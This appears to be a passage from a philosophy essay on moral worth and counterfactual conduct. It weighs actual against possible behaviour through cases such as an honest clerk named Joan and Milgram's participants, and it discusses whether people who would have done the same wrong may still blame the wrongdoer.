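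Counting only what people consciously want for its own sake does not help. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery out of respect for him as a person, but does not realise this is his motive and thinks he is doing wrong. Most philosophers who discuss the case think he deserves praise. We cannot rely on people's own explanations either, because a selfish donor may sincerely believe he gives out of moral concern. Ali concludes that acting from a good motive is already acting from some disposition, though perhaps a short-lived one that only resembles a virtue.

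The same seems true of Hurka's example of the man who kicks a dog. If he kicked it purely for the pleasure of hurting it, he presumably would not have bothered to kick a stuffed dog. But swapping in a stuffed dog is a small change to the actual circumstances. We can't infer from it what he would do in a war, and we don't need to. A Strong Actualist can also say that such facts only help identify his motive, and that the actual motive deserves the blame.

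What someone would have done may also affect how much praise an act deserves. Fearnley imagines two colleagues, Lola and Kirke, who each give a £500 bonus to charity for good reasons. Kirke's desire to help has a strength of 50, and he spends hours overcoming a desire of strength 49 to keep the money. Lola's desire to help has a strength of only 40, but she has no desire to keep the money. If praise depends only on the strength of the good desire, Kirke deserves more of it, which Fearnley finds unintuitive. A slightly stronger temptation would have stopped Kirke, whereas Lola could have faced one of strength 39 and still donated. People who admire overcoming temptation may still think Kirke deserves more praise.

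In *Dispositional Character, and the Value of Acts*, Cokelet describes a father, Randy, who goes to his son's soccer game and feels real love and pride. But Randy does not value his son very much in general, and he would have skipped the game without regret if his friends had invited him out drinking. Cokelet thinks Randy's attendance is worth less than a more devoted father's. Ali replies that the example works only because attending the game communicates how much Randy values his son. The value of rescuing a stranger does not depend on any such message, and Cokelet is willing to grant that a gangster's one rescue may be worth no less for being out of character.

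Hurka's argument works best for judging acts of this kind. It does not show that Maud and Peter are equally good people, since an act can be fully admirable even when its agent is not. Hurka allows that dispositions can have some value in themselves, though he thinks it is typically less than the value of actual virtuous motives and acts. He cites Ross's view that an unselfish person's state of mind is better than a selfish person's even when neither is exercising their disposition.

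### Why unrealised conduct still counts

Sorensen uses two versions of the story of Xavier and Yves to support the third claim. In the version where both men save the toddler, Xavier seems worthier because he would have helped in the other nearby situations too. But this might show only that what someone would have done in other situations can add to the worth of a good motive they already have.

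In the second version, the rescue is extremely dangerous and unlikely to succeed, and neither man attempts it. Xavier would have tried in every other situation under consideration, while Yves would not have tried in any of them, even if it had taken only a moment's effort. Sorensen thinks Xavier is far worthier, although neither has an actual rescue motive to his credit. This is closer to the case of Maud and Peter, neither of whom has ever had to resist the temptation to steal.

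A Strong Actualist may suspect that we are imagining Xavier as distressed by the child's danger and Yves as indifferent, which would be an actual difference between them. Sorensen rules this out by stipulating that they are alike in all relevant actual respects. So the case is persuasive only if we can imagine Xavier's readiness to help without also imagining that he already feels concern for the child.

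Sorensen also argues that Strong Actualism gives luck too much influence. In one example, Zander would be cruel and callous in every situation except one, in which he would be kind to a stranger. If that situation is the actual one, Strong Actualism implies that Zander is morally worthy. But a real Zander would probably have a long history of actual cruelty, which a Strong Actualist can count against him. To avoid this, we have to suppose that his one kind act is all he has ever had a chance to do. It still seems wrong to think well of him, but such a short moral history is hard to imagine.

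Schindler is a less extreme example. He loved risk, and Sorensen wonders whether he would have seen the rescue through if it had been boring. He also began the war as a profiteer and might never have helped without the events that led to his moral conversion. But he was more generous than his contemporaries, and many of the people he saved believed he would have helped them in other circumstances too. Sorensen concludes that he deserves real but limited praise.

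Harman and another philosopher, John Doris, have used experiments on obedience and helping to argue that people's characters differ much less than we think. Sorensen replies that even if everyone would behave alike across all situations, they would have equal moral worth only if Equalism were true. On Moderate Actualism, a student who has time and stops for a man in a doorway can deserve more credit than one who is late and walks past, even if each would have done the same in the other's place. This preserves differences in moral worth, but makes them depend partly on the students' timetables.

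### How much extra weight

Moderate Actualism does not specify how much more the actual situation counts. To see why this matters, suppose Ruth and Simon each have one actual situation and ten equally near alternatives. Ruth actually tries to rescue someone, but would do so in only three of the alternatives. Simon does not try, but would in eight of them. Each situation scores 1 if the person has a good motive to rescue and 0 if not. If the actual situation has weight *w* and each alternative has weight 1, then:

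moral worth = (*w* × actual score + total score in the alternatives) / (*w* + 10)

| Weight of the actual situation | Ruth | Simon | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Strong Possibilism) | 0.30 | 0.80 | Simon |
| 0.5 (Moderate Possibilism) | 0.33 | 0.76 | Simon |
| 1 (Equalism) | 0.36 | 0.73 | Simon |
| 3 (Moderate Actualism) | 0.46 | 0.62 | Simon |
| 5 (Moderate Actualism) | 0.53 | 0.53 | Neither |
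| 8 (Moderate Actualism) | 0.61 | 0.44 | Ruth |
| Alternatives count for nothing (Strong Actualism) | 1.00 | 0.00 | Ruth |

Sorensen argues that one good actual motive should not outweigh bad motives in all the alternatives combined, but that bad motives in just two alternatives should not outweigh it either. If we score bad motives as −1, this puts *w* between 2 and 10 in our example. Ruth overtakes Simon at *w* = 5, so two people could accept everything Sorensen argues for and still disagree about who is better.

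Sorensen also thinks nearer situations should count for more, and gives remote ones little or no weight. If the three nearest alternatives count double, and Ruth would attempt a rescue in all three but Simon in only one, Ruth overtakes Simon once *w* exceeds 3. Particularly good or evil motives may also deserve extra weight, even in somewhat more distant situations.

A weight means little unless we know how many alternatives there are. If we describe the ten alternatives more finely and get a hundred, with the same proportions of rescues, Ruth and Simon tie at a weight of 50 rather than 5. In both cases, the actual situation has a third of the total weight. With a hundred alternatives, Equalism gives the actual situation less than 1% of the total, which is almost the same as ignoring it. A weight of 2 would satisfy Sorensen's second claim but give the actual situation only about 2%. Anyone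 who thinks actual conduct counts most has to give it a large share of the total, not just more than any other single situation.

Maud and Peter have both left the money alone, so they tie on actual conduct. Suppose Maud would also leave it alone in all ten alternatives, and Peter in seven. If actual conduct has half the total weight, Maud scores 1 and Peter 0.85. If it has no weight, Maud still scores 1 and Peter scores 0.70. Giving more weight to actual conduct narrows the gap between them, but the gap disappears only if nothing else counts. Peter's score also depends on which alternatives we include, because he would do worse if more of them involved debt.

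## The view that only relevantly similar circumstances count

Peter's score depends on which situations we include, so anyone judging him by what he would do needs a rule for choosing them. Under the relevant-similarity restriction, only circumstances that resemble the actual ones in the respects that matter count. People apply something like this rule every day. Parents would mind if their babysitter would leave the baby alone whenever a friend called, but few would mind that she would leave if a gunman ordered her out of the house. It is much harder to explain why the friend's call is relevant and the gunman's order is not.

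### Whether remote worlds tell people apart

Sorensen ignores remote worlds, for a reason tucked away in a footnote. There may be a remote world in which Schindler tortures his workers, but there is also one in which Mother Teresa is a sadistic torturer, and another in which the Buddha is. Remote worlds "indict us all, or all of us not at all", so they tell us little about anyone in particular. The argument seems to go like this:

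1. Everyone does terrible things in some remote world.
2. So remote worlds do not distinguish one person from another.
3. Facts that do not distinguish people have little bearing on anyone's moral worth.

The second step does not follow from the first. Every bridge would collapse under some load, but bridges still differ in how well they would withstand a hurricane. To compare people, we have to ask what each would do in the *same* remote circumstances.

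Schindler's story suggests that the answers would differ. Occupied Poland is very remote from the circumstances of someone who has lived quietly in Dorset all her life. But the people who lived under the occupation behaved very differently from one another, which is why we admire Schindler, and the residents of Dorset would presumably differ too in the same circumstances. Milgram's participants also behaved differently from one another, in a situation none of them had met before.

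The example of Mother Teresa is persuasive because it changes her character. It is hard to think of circumstances in which she would enjoy torturing people with the character she actually had, so we imagine her with a different one. Sorensen is right that we learn nothing about her from such worlds. But a world can also be remote because the circumstances are strange while the person is the same, and the argument gives us no reason to ignore worlds like that.

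The third step is also doubtful, because we do not judge people only by comparing them. If every surgeon in a hospital would faint at the sight of blood, that would not help us choose between them, but it would still matter. Kant, likewise, was willing to call everyone a sinner if everyone's virtue would give way under enough temptation.

Curzer (2023) objects to a doctrine with a similar result, on which only ideal virtue counts as virtue. Since nobody's dispositions are perfect, the doctrine implies that nobody is virtuous. Curzer argues that this does not fit our moral experience or language, because most of us regard ourselves and others as virtuous in most respects, though not perfectly. This suggests a better reason for Sorensen to leave out some remote worlds, namely that we are not using a standard everyone fails when we call Maud honest. Kant could still answer that we use the word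 too generously.

Another reason for caution about remote circumstances is that it can be unclear what someone would do in them. We can say fairly confidently what Maud would do about a debt, because we know about her car and her friends. What she would do as a camp guard depends on how she came to be one, how long she had been there and who was standing next to her. The less a supposed situation resembles her life, the more of these details we have to supply ourselves, and different details may give different answers. This shows that some claims about remote circumstances are unsettled, but not that the settled ones are irrelevant.

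### A clerk with one weak spot

Joan has handled the wages at a furniture factory for thirty years without stealing anything. But she would take £2,000 from the safe if three things happened in the same month: her son was in trouble with a violent moneylender, the firm had just cheated her out of a bonus, and the colleague who checks the cash was away. If only two of these happened, she would leave the money alone. The three have never happened in the same month. Asking whether Joan is honest helps to compare the ways of drawing the line, because she would steal only in rare circumstances.

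Philosophers have met the same problem in analysing fragility. Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), list several difficulties for analysing a disposition by a single conditional, including one they call Achilles' heels. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, recounts their example of a very sturdy concrete block. The block withstands heavy blows, and nobody would call it fragile, but a chain reaction would break it if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force.

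A defender of the simple conditional analysis might try to exclude such freak accidents by describing the standard drop more precisely. Perhaps a fragile object is one that would break if somebody dropped it from exactly one metre, through air of a certain density, onto a surface of a certain hardness. But that might happen to be the very drop that breaks the block. And a crystal glass might survive that one drop while breaking in all the others, though it is obviously fragile. Manley and Wasserman conclude that we should consider many precise cases together:

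x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

M is the response, such as breaking, and a C-case is one way the condition C could come about. If C is being dropped, each combination of height, angle and surface is a different C-case. The block breaks in too few of these cases to be fragile, while the glass breaks in plenty. The formula also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, since the more fragile thing can break in more cases. A single conditional can't capture these degrees of fragility because it is either true or false.

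On this formula, Joan's honesty is a disposition to leave other people's money alone when it is in her care. She would do so in nearly all the cases, so she is honest in much the same way as the block is sturdy. In Sorensen's more extreme example, St Francis feels ill will towards lepers in exactly one situation, which happens to be the actual one. He is like a block that was never fragile but broke because its only fall was onto its weak corner.

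The suitable proportion seems to vary. Vetter notes that Manley and Wasserman began with "most" before settling on the more flexible wording. The flexibility is useful because a dog that would bite even one child in fifty is dangerous. But we cannot tell from the formula alone whether honesty is more like sturdiness or more like being safe with children.

Vetter also considers how precise the cases should be. She imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. On the usual account of counterfactuals, we cannot say of any of these drops that the object *would* break, because it survives in some of the closest worlds. So if each case covers many worlds, no case counts towards the object's fragility, and it is not fragile at all even though it nearly always breaks. Vetter therefore treats each case as a complete possible world, centred on the object at a particular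 time. Each drop then has a definite outcome, and we can ask whether the object breaks in enough of them.

This suits people, who are usually less predictable than concrete. If Joan had a tiny chance of pocketing some money on any given Friday, we would not want to deny that she is disposed to leave it alone. But there are infinitely many possible worlds, and Sorensen concedes that talking about proportions of them is problematic. Counting worlds also treats near and distant ones alike. Suppose Schindler would fail to attempt a rescue in most situations but would attempt one in those closest to the actual situation. Sorensen is inclined to think he would still be admirable, because his admirability is "more about the near than the many".

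### Likely circumstances

A natural way to weigh possible circumstances is by how likely they are. The philosophers Robert Adams and John Doris have defended probabilistic accounts of when we are justified in saying that someone has a virtue. Roughly, we can call Joan honest if she is very likely to act honestly when the occasion calls for it.

Suppose that in a given month there is a 1 in 100 chance that Joan's son is in trouble with a moneylender, a 1 in 50 chance that the firm has just cheated her, and a 1 in 10 chance that her colleague is away. If these are independent, the chance of all three in the same month is 1 in 50,000. Over thirty years, the chance that she steals at least once is about 0.7%, so by this measure she is extremely honest.

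But how likely she is to steal depends on what we take as given:

| What we suppose about the month | Chance that Joan steals |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1 in 50,000 |
| Her colleague is away | 1 in 5,000 |
| Her colleague is away and the firm has cheated her | 1 in 100 |
| All three pressures are present | Certain |

People can justify either calling Joan honest or declining to by choosing the first row or the last. We need to know which months call for honesty, and the worst month may seem to call for it most. The first row also depends as much on Joan's surroundings as on Joan. If her son moved to a town full of moneylenders, she would become more likely to steal without having changed.

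Justin Oakley, a philosopher who writes about medical ethics, rejects both Kant's standard and relying on probability alone. He argues that probabilities don't adequately reflect credit and fault, because people can take precautions against their own weaknesses. Suppose Joan knows that she broods over grievances, and has asked the firm never to leave her alone with the safe after a quarrel. Her colleague Derek has the same weakness and has done nothing about it, but is equally unlikely to steal because his children are careful with money. Joan seems to deserve credit for her precaution, while Derek may be at fault for taking none.

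Oakley holds that how a person would act in remote circumstances can sometimes show whether they have a virtue. He argues that medical graduates should develop dispositions that protect their patients' welfare against pressures. Repeatedly failing to serve the proper goals of medicine in emergencies might show that a doctor lacks the relevant virtue, however rare the emergencies are. It would be much less fair to judge Joan by how she would treat the wounded after a train crash. Oakley also looks to friendship for a principled way to decide when remote circumstances are revealing. Few friendships have to survive a prison sentence, but we would think less of a friend who would not write to us in prison.

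### Normal circumstances

Fearnley agrees we should ignore some possibilities, but thinks nearness is the wrong way to choose them. Aisha runs a marathon for charity. If she had fallen at the start and broken her ankle, she would have been motivated differently and would not have run. It seems wrong to give her any less credit for that. But the world in which she breaks her ankle may be very near, since a loose shoelace might be enough to make her fall. A tiny change in circumstances can make doing the right thing far harder.

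Fearnley therefore counts *normal* worlds instead of near ones. A world is normal to the extent that it conforms to the actual world's statistical and prescriptive norms. Statistical norms concern what usually happens, such as rain in a Scottish winter. Prescriptive norms concern what ought to happen, and include moral rules, laws, etiquette and the proper functioning of things like hearts and alarm clocks. People don't usually break an ankle at the start of a marathon, so we can ignore what Aisha would do if she broke hers.

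On Fearnley's theory, a right action is praiseworthy if the agent does it for the right reasons in the actual world and would do so in a range of normal worlds. The action deserves more praise if the agent would still do it in a larger number of normal worlds. Fearnley does not say how many worlds the range must include, only that there must be enough to ensure that the agent did not do the right thing by accident. Fearnley suspects that any exact number would be illusory.

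The theory has plausible implications in several cases. A politician volunteers partly out of concern for the poor and partly to help her career. It is normal for newspapers to ridicule politicians, so it matters whether she would still volunteer if it brought her bad publicity. If she would stop volunteering in many situations like this one, she deserves no praise. In another case, from the philosopher Julia Markovits, a man risks his life to save strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same moment. Fearnley replies that dogs and strangers do not normally need rescuing at the same time, so the man still deserves credit. Even in a park where they often did, this would happen in only a handful of the normal worlds.

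Joan's month of three pressures is abnormal, so it does not reduce the credit she deserves for locking the safe on Fridays. Fearnley also treats counterfactuals as an "epistemic tool" for measuring how robust a motive is, not as what gives an action its worth. In the terms used earlier, what Joan would do is evidentially relevant. This makes the restriction easier to defend, because a broken ankle could defeat even a strong motive, so Aisha's failure to run with one is poor evidence that her motive was weak. But the argument applies only to failures. We would learn a great deal about Aisha from knowing that she *would* have hobbled 26 miles on a broken ankle, even though the circumstances are just as abnormal.

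The two kinds of norm can also conflict. Suppose village cricket clubs hardly ever check their treasurers' books, though their rules require it. A month in which nobody checks Peter's books is then statistically normal but prescriptively abnormal. Fearnley says that meeting either kind of norm makes a world more normal, other things being equal, but in this case the world meets one norm and violates the other.

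A deeper worry is that what counts as normal depends on a person's surroundings. Suppose two customs officers would each accept any bribe, but one works where smugglers offer bribes every week and the other where nobody has offered one for decades. Bribe offers are normal only for the first officer, so on this view only he loses credit for his honest days. Yet one of the main reasons for looking beyond actual conduct was to stop people from earning a good name through lucky circumstances, as the second officer does.

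### When the prompt and the reasons remain

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks even very unlikely circumstances can matter. He illustrates this with Oscar Wilde's play *The Importance of Being Earnest*, in which Gwendolen says she could only love a man called Ernest. Her suitor's name is really Jack. People seldom change their names, but if her affection would disappear when she learned his real name, it doesn't seem to be love.

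As Hurley explains in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit's book of 2015, Pettit regards friendship, honesty and respect as having the same structure. Each requires someone to provide a simpler benefit in various other circumstances as well as the actual ones. An honest person tells you the truth, and would also do so if it were inconvenient. Pettit's reasons for valuing this have more to do with trust than with praise. He limits the circumstances that count with three constraints:

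1. The prompt for the behaviour is still there. Honesty does not require telling people things they have no need to know.
2. The balance of reasons still supports the behaviour. A friend may skip a visit to your sickbed because of a medical emergency of her own.
3. The variation is modest, meaning that it leaves intact the disposition from which the person acts. You can be my friend today even if you would stop helping me after our friendship had come to a natural end.

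None of these requires the circumstances to be likely, near or normal. In Joan's bad month, the prompt is still there because the wages are in her care. It is less clear whether the reasons still support leaving them there. If the moneylender would kill her son and she had no other way to pay him, the month may not count against her at all. If she could have borrowed from her sister, it does count, as long as the variation is modest.

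The modesty constraint has the strange consequence that Joan seems to do better if her honesty is more easily destroyed. Suppose the three pressures would only overcome her honesty, so that she stole the money with a bad conscience and returned to her usual self afterwards. Her failure would count against her, because she would still have the disposition. But if the same pressures would destroy her honesty completely, the variation would no longer be modest, and her failure would not count. Gwendolen benefits in the same way. If learning Jack's name would destroy her affection, the constraint excludes the very circumstance that was supposed to show she does not love him.

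We could avoid this by saying that only certain changes excuse the loss of a disposition. A complete change in the beloved's character might excuse it, but a new name or haircut would not. But to decide which changes count, we already have to know which changes love should survive.

Hurley also doubts that behaving well in the right circumstances is enough. If someone conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do you favours even more reliably than your friends do, you might be glad of the favours, but the stranger would not be your friend. Similarly, a clerk who became sick at the touch of other people's banknotes would pass every test in this section without caring about honesty. If Hurley is right, we could have a perfect rule for choosing circumstances and still not learn everything we want to know about Joan.

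The different criteria give these verdicts on her:

| Criterion | How much the theft she would commit matters | Verdict on Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's test, read strictly | One failure is decisive | Not honest |
| Nearness | A little, because three things must change at once | Less worthy than a clerk who would never steal |
| Suitable proportion | It is one kind of case among many | Honest |
| Probability | It has a chance of 1 in 50,000 each month | Honest |
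| Probability with credit and fault | It depends on whether she guards against it | Honest, with extra credit for precautions |
| Normality | Not at all, if the combination is abnormal | Full credit for her honest acts |
| Pettit's constraints | It depends on her reasons and on whether her honesty would survive | Honest only if the case is excluded |

Most of these verdicts are favourable, but they are less reassuring than they may seem because nearly all the criteria include an adjustable term, such as "near", "suitable", "normal" or "modest". Someone who disliked a verdict could adjust the term until the verdict changed.

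### Whether "relevant" assumes the verdict

The similarity account of counterfactuals raises the same suspicion, because the word "similar" can be adjusted. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Alan Hájek quotes Nelson Goodman's description of similarity as "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Hájek is criticizing a theory of what makes counterfactuals true, not a rule about which of them matter morally. But such a rule also needs a way to measure resemblance, so it faces many of the same difficulties.

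One problem is that ordinary similarity gives the wrong answers. Suppose you arrive one minute early for an appointment after a long journey, and we ask whether you would have been on time if you had got lost. In the most similar world where you get lost, you take a wrong turning for a few seconds and still arrive on time. But perhaps the most likely way to get lost was to miss a turn-off, which would have delayed you by half an hour. In an older example from the philosopher Kit Fine, we suppose that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. Yet a world in which the button fails is much more like ours than one in which nuclear war destroys cities.

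The same thing happens with Peter, who has no debts. The most similar world in which he is in debt is presumably one where he owes the milkman a pound, and he would not rob the club over that. If we ask about *bad* debts instead, the most similar world is one where his debt is barely bad enough to count. Judging people by the most similar circumstances therefore tends to give them the mildest version of every test.

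Lewis responded to Fine's example by specifying what should count as similarity. Roughly, the closest worlds avoid large violations of the laws of nature and then match actual history exactly for as long as possible. Hájek finds the results absurd. On Lewis's rules, if all the people who never clicked their fingers last year had done so at some time during the year, they would all have done it at the last possible moment, midnight on New Year's Eve.

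We can avoid such results by leaving the ordering of worlds unspecified and adjusting it to fit our judgements about particular cases. Hájek objects that similarity then becomes a "black box" that makes no predictions. Because it could have fitted any judgement, fitting ours does not support it, and it cannot help with hard cases. The same objection applies to the relevant-similarity restriction. If we call Peter's debt irrelevant because we already think he is honest, we cannot then use its irrelevance as a reason to think he is honest.

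Hájek also suspects that normality would do no better than similarity. He argues against a proposal on which worlds with atypical events count as less similar to ours. If we divide the universe into small regions, the proposal implies that if you had blinked just now, nothing atypical would have happened in the first region, or in the second, and so on. It follows that nothing atypical would ever have happened anywhere, which is hard to believe. Fearnley uses normality to select the worlds that matter, not to explain what makes counterfactuals true, so this argument does not apply directly, but a related problem does. If each of a hundred independent misfortunes has a 1% chance of happening to Joan in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Since each misfortune is abnormal and so is a year without any, ignoring what she would do in every abnormal situation means ignoring much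 of an ordinary life.

Hájek would replace similarity with chance. On his account, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when:

the chance of C given A = 1, at a time shortly before A would have happened, but not *too* shortly before.

Few claims about people meet this standard. Hájek accepts that most of the counterfactuals we assert are false, though many are close enough to the truth for everyday purposes. But we can also say that if Peter had fallen into debt, there was a 70% chance that he would have stolen. This claim weighs all the debts he might have had by their probability, rather than favouring the smallest one. We still have to decide whether to ask about debts at all, and whether to include all debts or only crushing ones.

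The share of circumstances in which Joan steals can vary widely with how we describe those circumstances, even though Joan herself stays the same. Each of her three pressures is either present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and she steals in one of them, or 12.5%. Suppose we instead distinguish ten kinds of family emergency, any of which would move her as much as the moneylender. She then steals in ten of 44 combinations, or about 23%. If we recognise only one kind of emergency but distinguish ten kinds of uneventful month, she steals in one of 44, or about 2%.

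Weighting the combinations by their chances removes this problem, because splitting an uneventful month into ten kinds does not make uneventful months more likely. But we still have to decide which features two situations must share to be relevantly similar. If they must share every detail, only the actual situation qualifies, and the restriction becomes Strong Actualism. If we require only that Joan has someone else's money within reach, even very strange months count. Any position in between needs an argument for keeping some details and dropping others.

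### Letting the purpose decide

A promising reply is that the purpose of the judgement determines which details to keep. Joan's employer wants to know whether the wages are safe, so he should consider what is liable to happen in a wages office. He can list these circumstances before he knows anything about Joan. The list might include quarrels over pay, family troubles and absent colleagues, but not invasion by a foreign army. Two managers who disagree about Joan could agree on the list, so it does not depend on a verdict about her.

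The employer can also work out how much a rare failing matters. If Joan has a 1 in 50,000 chance each month of stealing £2,000, the expected loss is four pence a month, which he can ignore. The same chance would be alarming in someone who guarded a stock of smallpox virus. This is why "suitable proportion" should vary from one judgement to another, and why Oakley can reasonably judge doctors by emergencies that would be irrelevant to judging a wages clerk.

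If the purpose determines which circumstances are relevant, though, resemblance matters less than the name of the restriction suggests. A factory fire is nothing like a quiet night, but anyone who hires a nightwatchman should care what he would do in a fire, because dealing with it is part of the job. We could say that the two situations are similar "in the respects that matter", since the watchman has the same duties in both, but we would know this only because we had already considered the purpose.

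People can also describe the same purpose in different ways. A rare theft is unimportant if the purpose is "keeping the wages safe", but it might matter if the purpose is "employing people we can respect". A manager who wanted to get rid of Joan could choose whichever description suited him. Agreeing on the purpose before investigating her would prevent some of this, but people could still disagree about what the firm should want from its clerks.

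The reply is weakest when the judgement has no practical purpose. Suppose Joan has died and a biographer, who knows everything she did and would have done, wonders whether she was honest. Nobody's wages are at stake any more. Saying that the purpose is to find out how honest she was only restates the biographer's question. One reader might say that a month like that would break almost anybody, and another that Joan was honest only as long as it wasn't too hard for her. To settle it, they would have to decide how much pressure an honest person should be able to withstand. That would tell them whether the month was relevant, but it would also decide whether Joan was honest.

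## Whether someone who would have done the same may blame

Joan's biographer wants a verdict on her whole character. It may be easier to decide whether a weakness like hers disqualifies someone from blaming other people. Suppose Colin, the treasurer of the next village's club, stole to pay off a debt, and Peter is indignant about the theft. If Peter had once robbed his own club, Colin could answer, "Who are you to blame me?" In fact Peter has never robbed anybody, but he would have in Colin's place.

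Philosophers call this *subjunctive hypocrisy*, which is blaming someone for a wrong that one has not committed but would commit in their position. Isserow uses the term Symmetry View for the position that it removes a person's standing to blame, just as ordinary hypocrisy does. On her own Asymmetry View, only ordinary hypocrisy removes that standing, so Peter may blame Colin.

The dispute is about whether Peter may be indignant with Colin at all, as well as what he may say. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, imagines a man who keeps interrupting his partner. His friends may have to keep quiet because it is none of their business, but most of them can still be privately indignant. A friend who treats his own partner the same way is not entitled even to feel indignant.

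### The lack of commitment behind the conditional

Todd argues that people have standing to blame if and only if they are committed to the values that condemn the act. Past offences matter only as evidence of whether they have that commitment. A man who abandoned his wife and baby at 25, but is a devoted husband and father at 45, may blame a young man who does the same, although his blame should reflect his own history. By the same reasoning, someone with a clean record lacks standing if he is not committed to those values.

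Todd illustrates this with three shopkeepers. Simon shoplifts from other shops. Sebastian keeps setting out to shoplift, but each time his car breaks down or the shop is closed. Samuel would like to shoplift but has no car and no suitable shop within walking distance, which he regrets. Each man is furious when he hears that someone has stolen from his own shop. Todd thinks that none of the three is entitled to his anger, because only luck separates them, and a difference in moral standing can't be merely a difference in luck.

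On Todd's account, Peter's present lack of commitment disqualifies him from blaming, rather than the fact that he would have done the same, which is true because of that lack. This makes the Symmetry View less odd than it first sounds, since it does not punish Peter for a theft in another possible world. What he would do is evidence of how little he cares about other people's money now.

We can't infer much about Peter from the shopkeepers, though, because Sebastian has tried to steal and Samuel wishes he could, while Peter has never wanted the club's money. Todd says that commitment to a value requires at least endorsing it and being motivated to some degree to act on it. Peter thinks theft is wrong, and this presumably has some influence on him while he is solvent. By that minimal definition, he may be committed to honesty, and free to blame Colin, even though he would do what Colin did.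 To deny that he may blame Colin, we have to say that his commitment is too weak and explain how strong it would need to be.

### Superiority and equality

Rivera López (2017), in *The fragility of our moral standing to blame*, reaches the Symmetry View in another way. He argues that standing is less exposed to luck than many philosophers take blameworthiness to be, and that people are justified in blaming others less often than we might expect. Isserow sets out his argument, which goes roughly like this:

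1. To have standing to blame someone, a person must be morally superior to them in some specific respect.
2. Superiority is a matter of character, meaning how a person would act in certain circumstances.
3. Someone who would have acted as the wrongdoer did is not superior in that respect.
4. So they have no standing to blame the wrongdoer.

Rivera López accepts that there is almost nothing for which a serial killer can blame other people. Isserow replies with the example of Omar Little, a character in the television series *The Wire* who robs drug dealers and kills many people. A rival gang breaks a Sunday truce by trying to kill him while he is taking his grandmother to church, and he is outraged. His outrage does not seem inappropriate. If anything, it shows how bad the attack was, since even he would not have done it.

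This counts against requiring the blamer to be a better person overall, but not against requiring him to be better in one respect, because Omar does respect the truce. Isserow has a second case against this narrower requirement. Carl and Cara are both committed environmentalists, but Cara is more committed. One day she throws a cigarette end out of a car window, and Carl blames her. He can admit that she generally does far more for the environment than he does, and add that she of all people should know better. If he can, blame does not have to involve a claim to be better even in the relevant respect.

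Isserow also lists Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller among the defenders of the Symmetry View, but their position is harder to classify. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, they define a hypocrite as someone who has broken a rule and is disposed, without good reason, to blame others but not herself for breaking it. Peter has broken no rule about theft, so by this definition he is not a hypocrite. Yet their explanation of why hypocrites lose standing does not depend on the past offence. They argue that everyone's right to blame comes from the equality of persons, and that someone who exempts herself from blame implicitly rejects that equality, which is the basis of her own right to blame, and so forfeits the right.

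If this is correct, how Peter would judge himself after stealing matters more than whether he would steal. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who believes lying is wrong but keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful every time. They think she may blame other liars. Likewise, if Peter would steal and then condemn himself as harshly as he condemns Colin, he keeps his standing. If he would tell himself that his own case was different, he may lose it even though he never took the money. His standing would then still depend on what he would do in other circumstances, but not on the behaviour that Todd and Rivera López ask about.

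Fritz and Miller accept the explanation's awkward implication that someone who is unfairly disposed to excuse one colleague loses the standing to blame the others. Todd objects that terrorists who attack a Western city could then silence its citizens by pointing out that the citizens were less angry about a similar attack in Turkey. The citizens may well be at fault for caring less about the victims in Turkey, but it seems more accurate to say that they are unfair in how they use their right to blame than that they lack it.

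### Who may blame Milgram's participants

The Symmetry View matters more if many people resemble Peter, and Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism, subjunctive hypocrisy and standing to blame*, argues that most of us do. He applies Todd's account to the people who obeyed the experimenter in Milgram's studies of obedience. They did something seriously wrong that they could have avoided with very little sacrifice. Piovarchy concludes that they were blameworthy and not committed enough to the values that condemn what they did. Most of us would have acted as they did for similar reasons, he argues, so at least 80% of us lack the standing to blame them.

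That is the share of participants who reached 225 volts. Fewer went to the end, so the number of people who may blame a participant could depend on how far he went. The statistics also don't show which group any individual belongs to. Todd observes that a person told "you would have done the same" can reply that nobody knows this.

A bigger problem is how much commitment Piovarchy requires. Milgram's participants were visibly distressed, so they were presumably motivated to some degree to stop. They meet Todd's minimum, and so would most people who would have obeyed. Piovarchy has to require more than that. His three reasons for thinking that the participants fell short support a higher standard, since someone who tortures a stranger to avoid an awkward conversation doesn't care enough about the stranger. But that standard may also disqualify people from blaming in many ordinary cases. In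 *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, he accepts that commitment comes in degrees and that there may be no sharp point at which it becomes sufficient.

Todd doubts that one could consistently go further and say that, because anyone would have done the same, *nobody* may blame a wrongdoer who is still blameworthy. If anyone would have done it, perhaps it was not reasonable to expect better. Piovarchy does not go that far, because he leaves up to a fifth of us free to blame. The participants who refused also show that refusing was possible.

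### What counts as a comparable circumstance

Isserow thinks results like Piovarchy's are a reason to reject the Symmetry View. She begins with Nagel's emigrant to Argentina, who would have served in a concentration camp if he had stayed in Germany. Suppose he has never believed in Aryan superiority or shown any ill will towards Jewish people, and is infuriated when he hears about the camps. Isserow thinks he is entitled to his anger, and that it would be more worrying if he felt none. If he is not entitled to it, many of us aren't either, because the experiments suggest we would have done no better. The Symmetry View would therefore leave many of us without standing to blame even the worst wrongdoers.

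One reply is that people today know about the Nazis and would recognise a revival of their ideology. Isserow agrees that this knowledge might protect us, just as having read about Milgram would probably protect us in his laboratory. But she thinks the reply misses the point, because a comparable circumstance would have to test us as much as theirs tested them, and find us as unprepared. We might then act differently from them and still show the same lack of commitment.

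So the claim that we would have done the same can mean several things, and they have very different consequences:

| What "in their place" means | Would most of us do the same? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The same events, with our present knowledge | Isserow hopes not | We may blame them, even on the Symmetry View |
| A different test, equally hard and equally unexpected | Isserow thinks it quite possible | We may not blame them, on the Symmetry View |
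| The same events, after the same upbringing | Perhaps | They may be less culpable, whoever is blaming them |
| The same events, with their character | Yes, trivially | Nothing |

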